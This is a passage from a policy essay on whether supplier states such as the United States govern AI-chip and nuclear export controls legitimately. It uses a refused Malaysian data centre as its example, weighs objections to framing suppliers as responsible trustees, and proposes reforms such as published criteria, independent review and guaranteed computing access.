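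Under a trust, once the data centre met the conditions, it could demand the licence itself from Washington and ask the other states with a chokepoint in the chip's production not to obstruct the sale. It would still have to pay for the chips and wait its turn, because the duty would bind governments, not Nvidia. If BIS had a sound reason to keep the chips out of the building, the supplier states would owe the centre a substitute, such as reserved time on secure servers abroad at a comparable price.

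Suppose BIS was right, because a manager at the centre had secretly agreed to sell 3,000 of the chips to a smuggler. Refusing the order would be correct under all three duties. But if Washington had only a privilege, it could refuse and stay silent, and the manager might keep his job and try again with another supplier. A duty to answer would normally require BIS to tell the Malaysian authorities enough to investigate, unless that would expose an informant. Under a trust, the hospitals could still get computing time, which, unlike chips, can't be physically smuggled.

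### Objections to the responsibility framing

A supplier can call itself responsible without changing what it does. In July 2005, when President Bush promised to open nuclear trade with India, the two governments' joint statement described India as a "responsible state with advanced nuclear technology". The description helped to justify an exception for one country, and other governments had no published criteria for earning the same title. A simple test is whether the supplier can name a sale it would have to approve, or a control it would have to drop, because of its responsibility. If it can't, the word has changed only how its power is described.

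The usual reply is that critics can hold even an insincere claim of responsibility against the supplier. Buchanan and Keohane count a wide gap between an institution's professed goals and its conduct against its legitimacy, so a supplier that professes to protect everyone is easier to embarrass than one that professes nothing. This reply has some force in a democracy with a free press. But no one is obliged to hear the Malaysian data centre's argument, so the centre gets little in return for accepting the supplier's authority.

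A second complaint is that suppliers have appointed themselves as trustees. A court can remove a private trustee who neglects the beneficiaries, but no court can remove the United States from that role. The Non-Aligned Movement rejects such self-appointment in the nuclear field. In its May 2026 statement, it says that each state is responsible for nuclear safety and security, and that any common security rules should come from the IAEA.

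More accountability won't necessarily make control more legitimate, because officials can be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which was long much more accountable to its largest donors than to the people its decisions affected. BIS answers to the president and Congress. A bill that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 would require Congress to approve individual AI chip licences, according to Völkerrechtsblog. That would make the system more accountable to American voters, but not to foreign buyers.

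Buchanan and Keohane object to the obvious remedy, asking for every state's consent, because it would give tyrannies a veto and because a weak state's consent is hardly voluntary when refusing would seriously harm it. Malaysia might sign whatever Washington proposed to get its chips. Buchanan and Keohane rely instead on public justification and on outside groups that collect information and challenge the institution. This is a reasonable reply for nuclear trade, where institutes and journalists have followed the suppliers for decades. But it depends on suppliers publishing something to challenge, and it still gives excluded states no way to replace a bad trustee. Only shared control, as in the IAEA's fuel bank, fully answers the complaint.

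A duty to prevent harm could also make suppliers refuse more sales. An official who approves a shipment that ends up in a weapons laboratory will have to explain herself, perhaps to Congress. If she refuses a hospital, patients in Kuala Lumpur may wait longer for a diagnosis, but nobody will trace the delay to her. A supplier that regards every risky sale as a breach of duty makes this imbalance worse. Concern about harm can also grow from suspicion of particular buyers into an expectation for everyone, as shown by the pressure on other countries to follow the Emirates in giving up uranium enrichment.

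This is a good objection to imposing only a duty to prevent harm. Adding a duty to answer makes refusal harder, because the official must give a reason that survives review. A duty of access makes it harder still, because the supplier must find a substitute each time it refuses. Suppliers should also count the harm that a refusal can cause, since a buyer turned away by a careful seller may go to one that requires no inspections.

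Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which is assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. This objection applies mainly to the trust. The United States can supply chips to Malaysia, but that alone doesn't show that it must. Someone would have to explain why the duty falls on the United States rather than on the Netherlands, Taiwan or Malaysia's own government, and how these governments should divide the cost.

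The objection is weak where Washington itself blocks a sale. But suppliers would have to agree to any duty to subsidise chips for countries that can't afford them, probably in return for help with enforcement. Without such an agreement, a supplier could have a duty to give poor countries a fair hearing and not interfere with them, but no duty to provide hardware.

### What would make the change real

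Six changes would give a refused buyer something it could use. Most have a partial precedent.

- Published criteria. The IAEA's fuel bank shows that a supplier of dangerous material can tell every country in advance what it must do. For chips, the criteria could cover inspections, customer checks and records of where each processor is.
- Reasons. BIS would tell each refused buyer which criterion it failed, and publish yearly totals of refusals by country and ground. NSG members could do the same. Before a major new rule, suppliers could invite comments from foreign governments and answer the main ones in public. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the notice-and-comment procedures of domestic law in this way.
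- Review by someone who did not make the decision. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson for people on its Al-Qaida sanctions list, who can question governments about the evidence against a person. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the committee unanimously rejects it or the Council overrules it. A similar reviewer, with access to secret files, could hear cases like the Malaysian one.
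- Guaranteed access. Suppliers would place computing capacity under joint control and agree in advance on the few grounds for cutting a user off. The capacity would have to come on top of a buyer's chance to get its own chips, or it would meet the same suspicion as guaranteed fuel.
- Limits on the suppliers themselves. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia would face the same checks as a public one, and developers in the United States would face the same safety rules as foreign ones. Each control could also expire after two or three years unless the supplier showed that the danger remained, which would give the inequality the possible end that Tannenwald thinks it needs. In the nuclear case, the limit that matters most to excluded states is disarmament.
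- A seat for buyers. Keohane (2006), in *The Contingent Legitimacy of Multilateralism*, describes truly multilateral organisations as open to all states that meet specified criteria. States that import chips or nuclear equipment could help to set the criteria and choose the reviewer, while suppliers went on deciding individual licences and keeping intelligence to themselves. No single state should have a veto, or Russia's conduct in Wassenaar would become the normal way to stop a rule.

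Suppliers would give up the least by publishing criteria and giving reasons, so these steps are the most likely to come first. They would help an honest buyer that had failed a condition by mistake, but not one that Washington wanted to refuse for commercial reasons, because officials can usually find a security argument afterwards. Independent review and limits on American companies matter more for that buyer, since together they would give Washington more to lose by using a pretext.

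Guaranteed access is the hardest change to obtain, but an excluded state can recognise it as real more easily than any other change, because a government can't pretend to have handed control of a data centre to someone else. A government can, however, publish excellent reasons for years without approving a sale.
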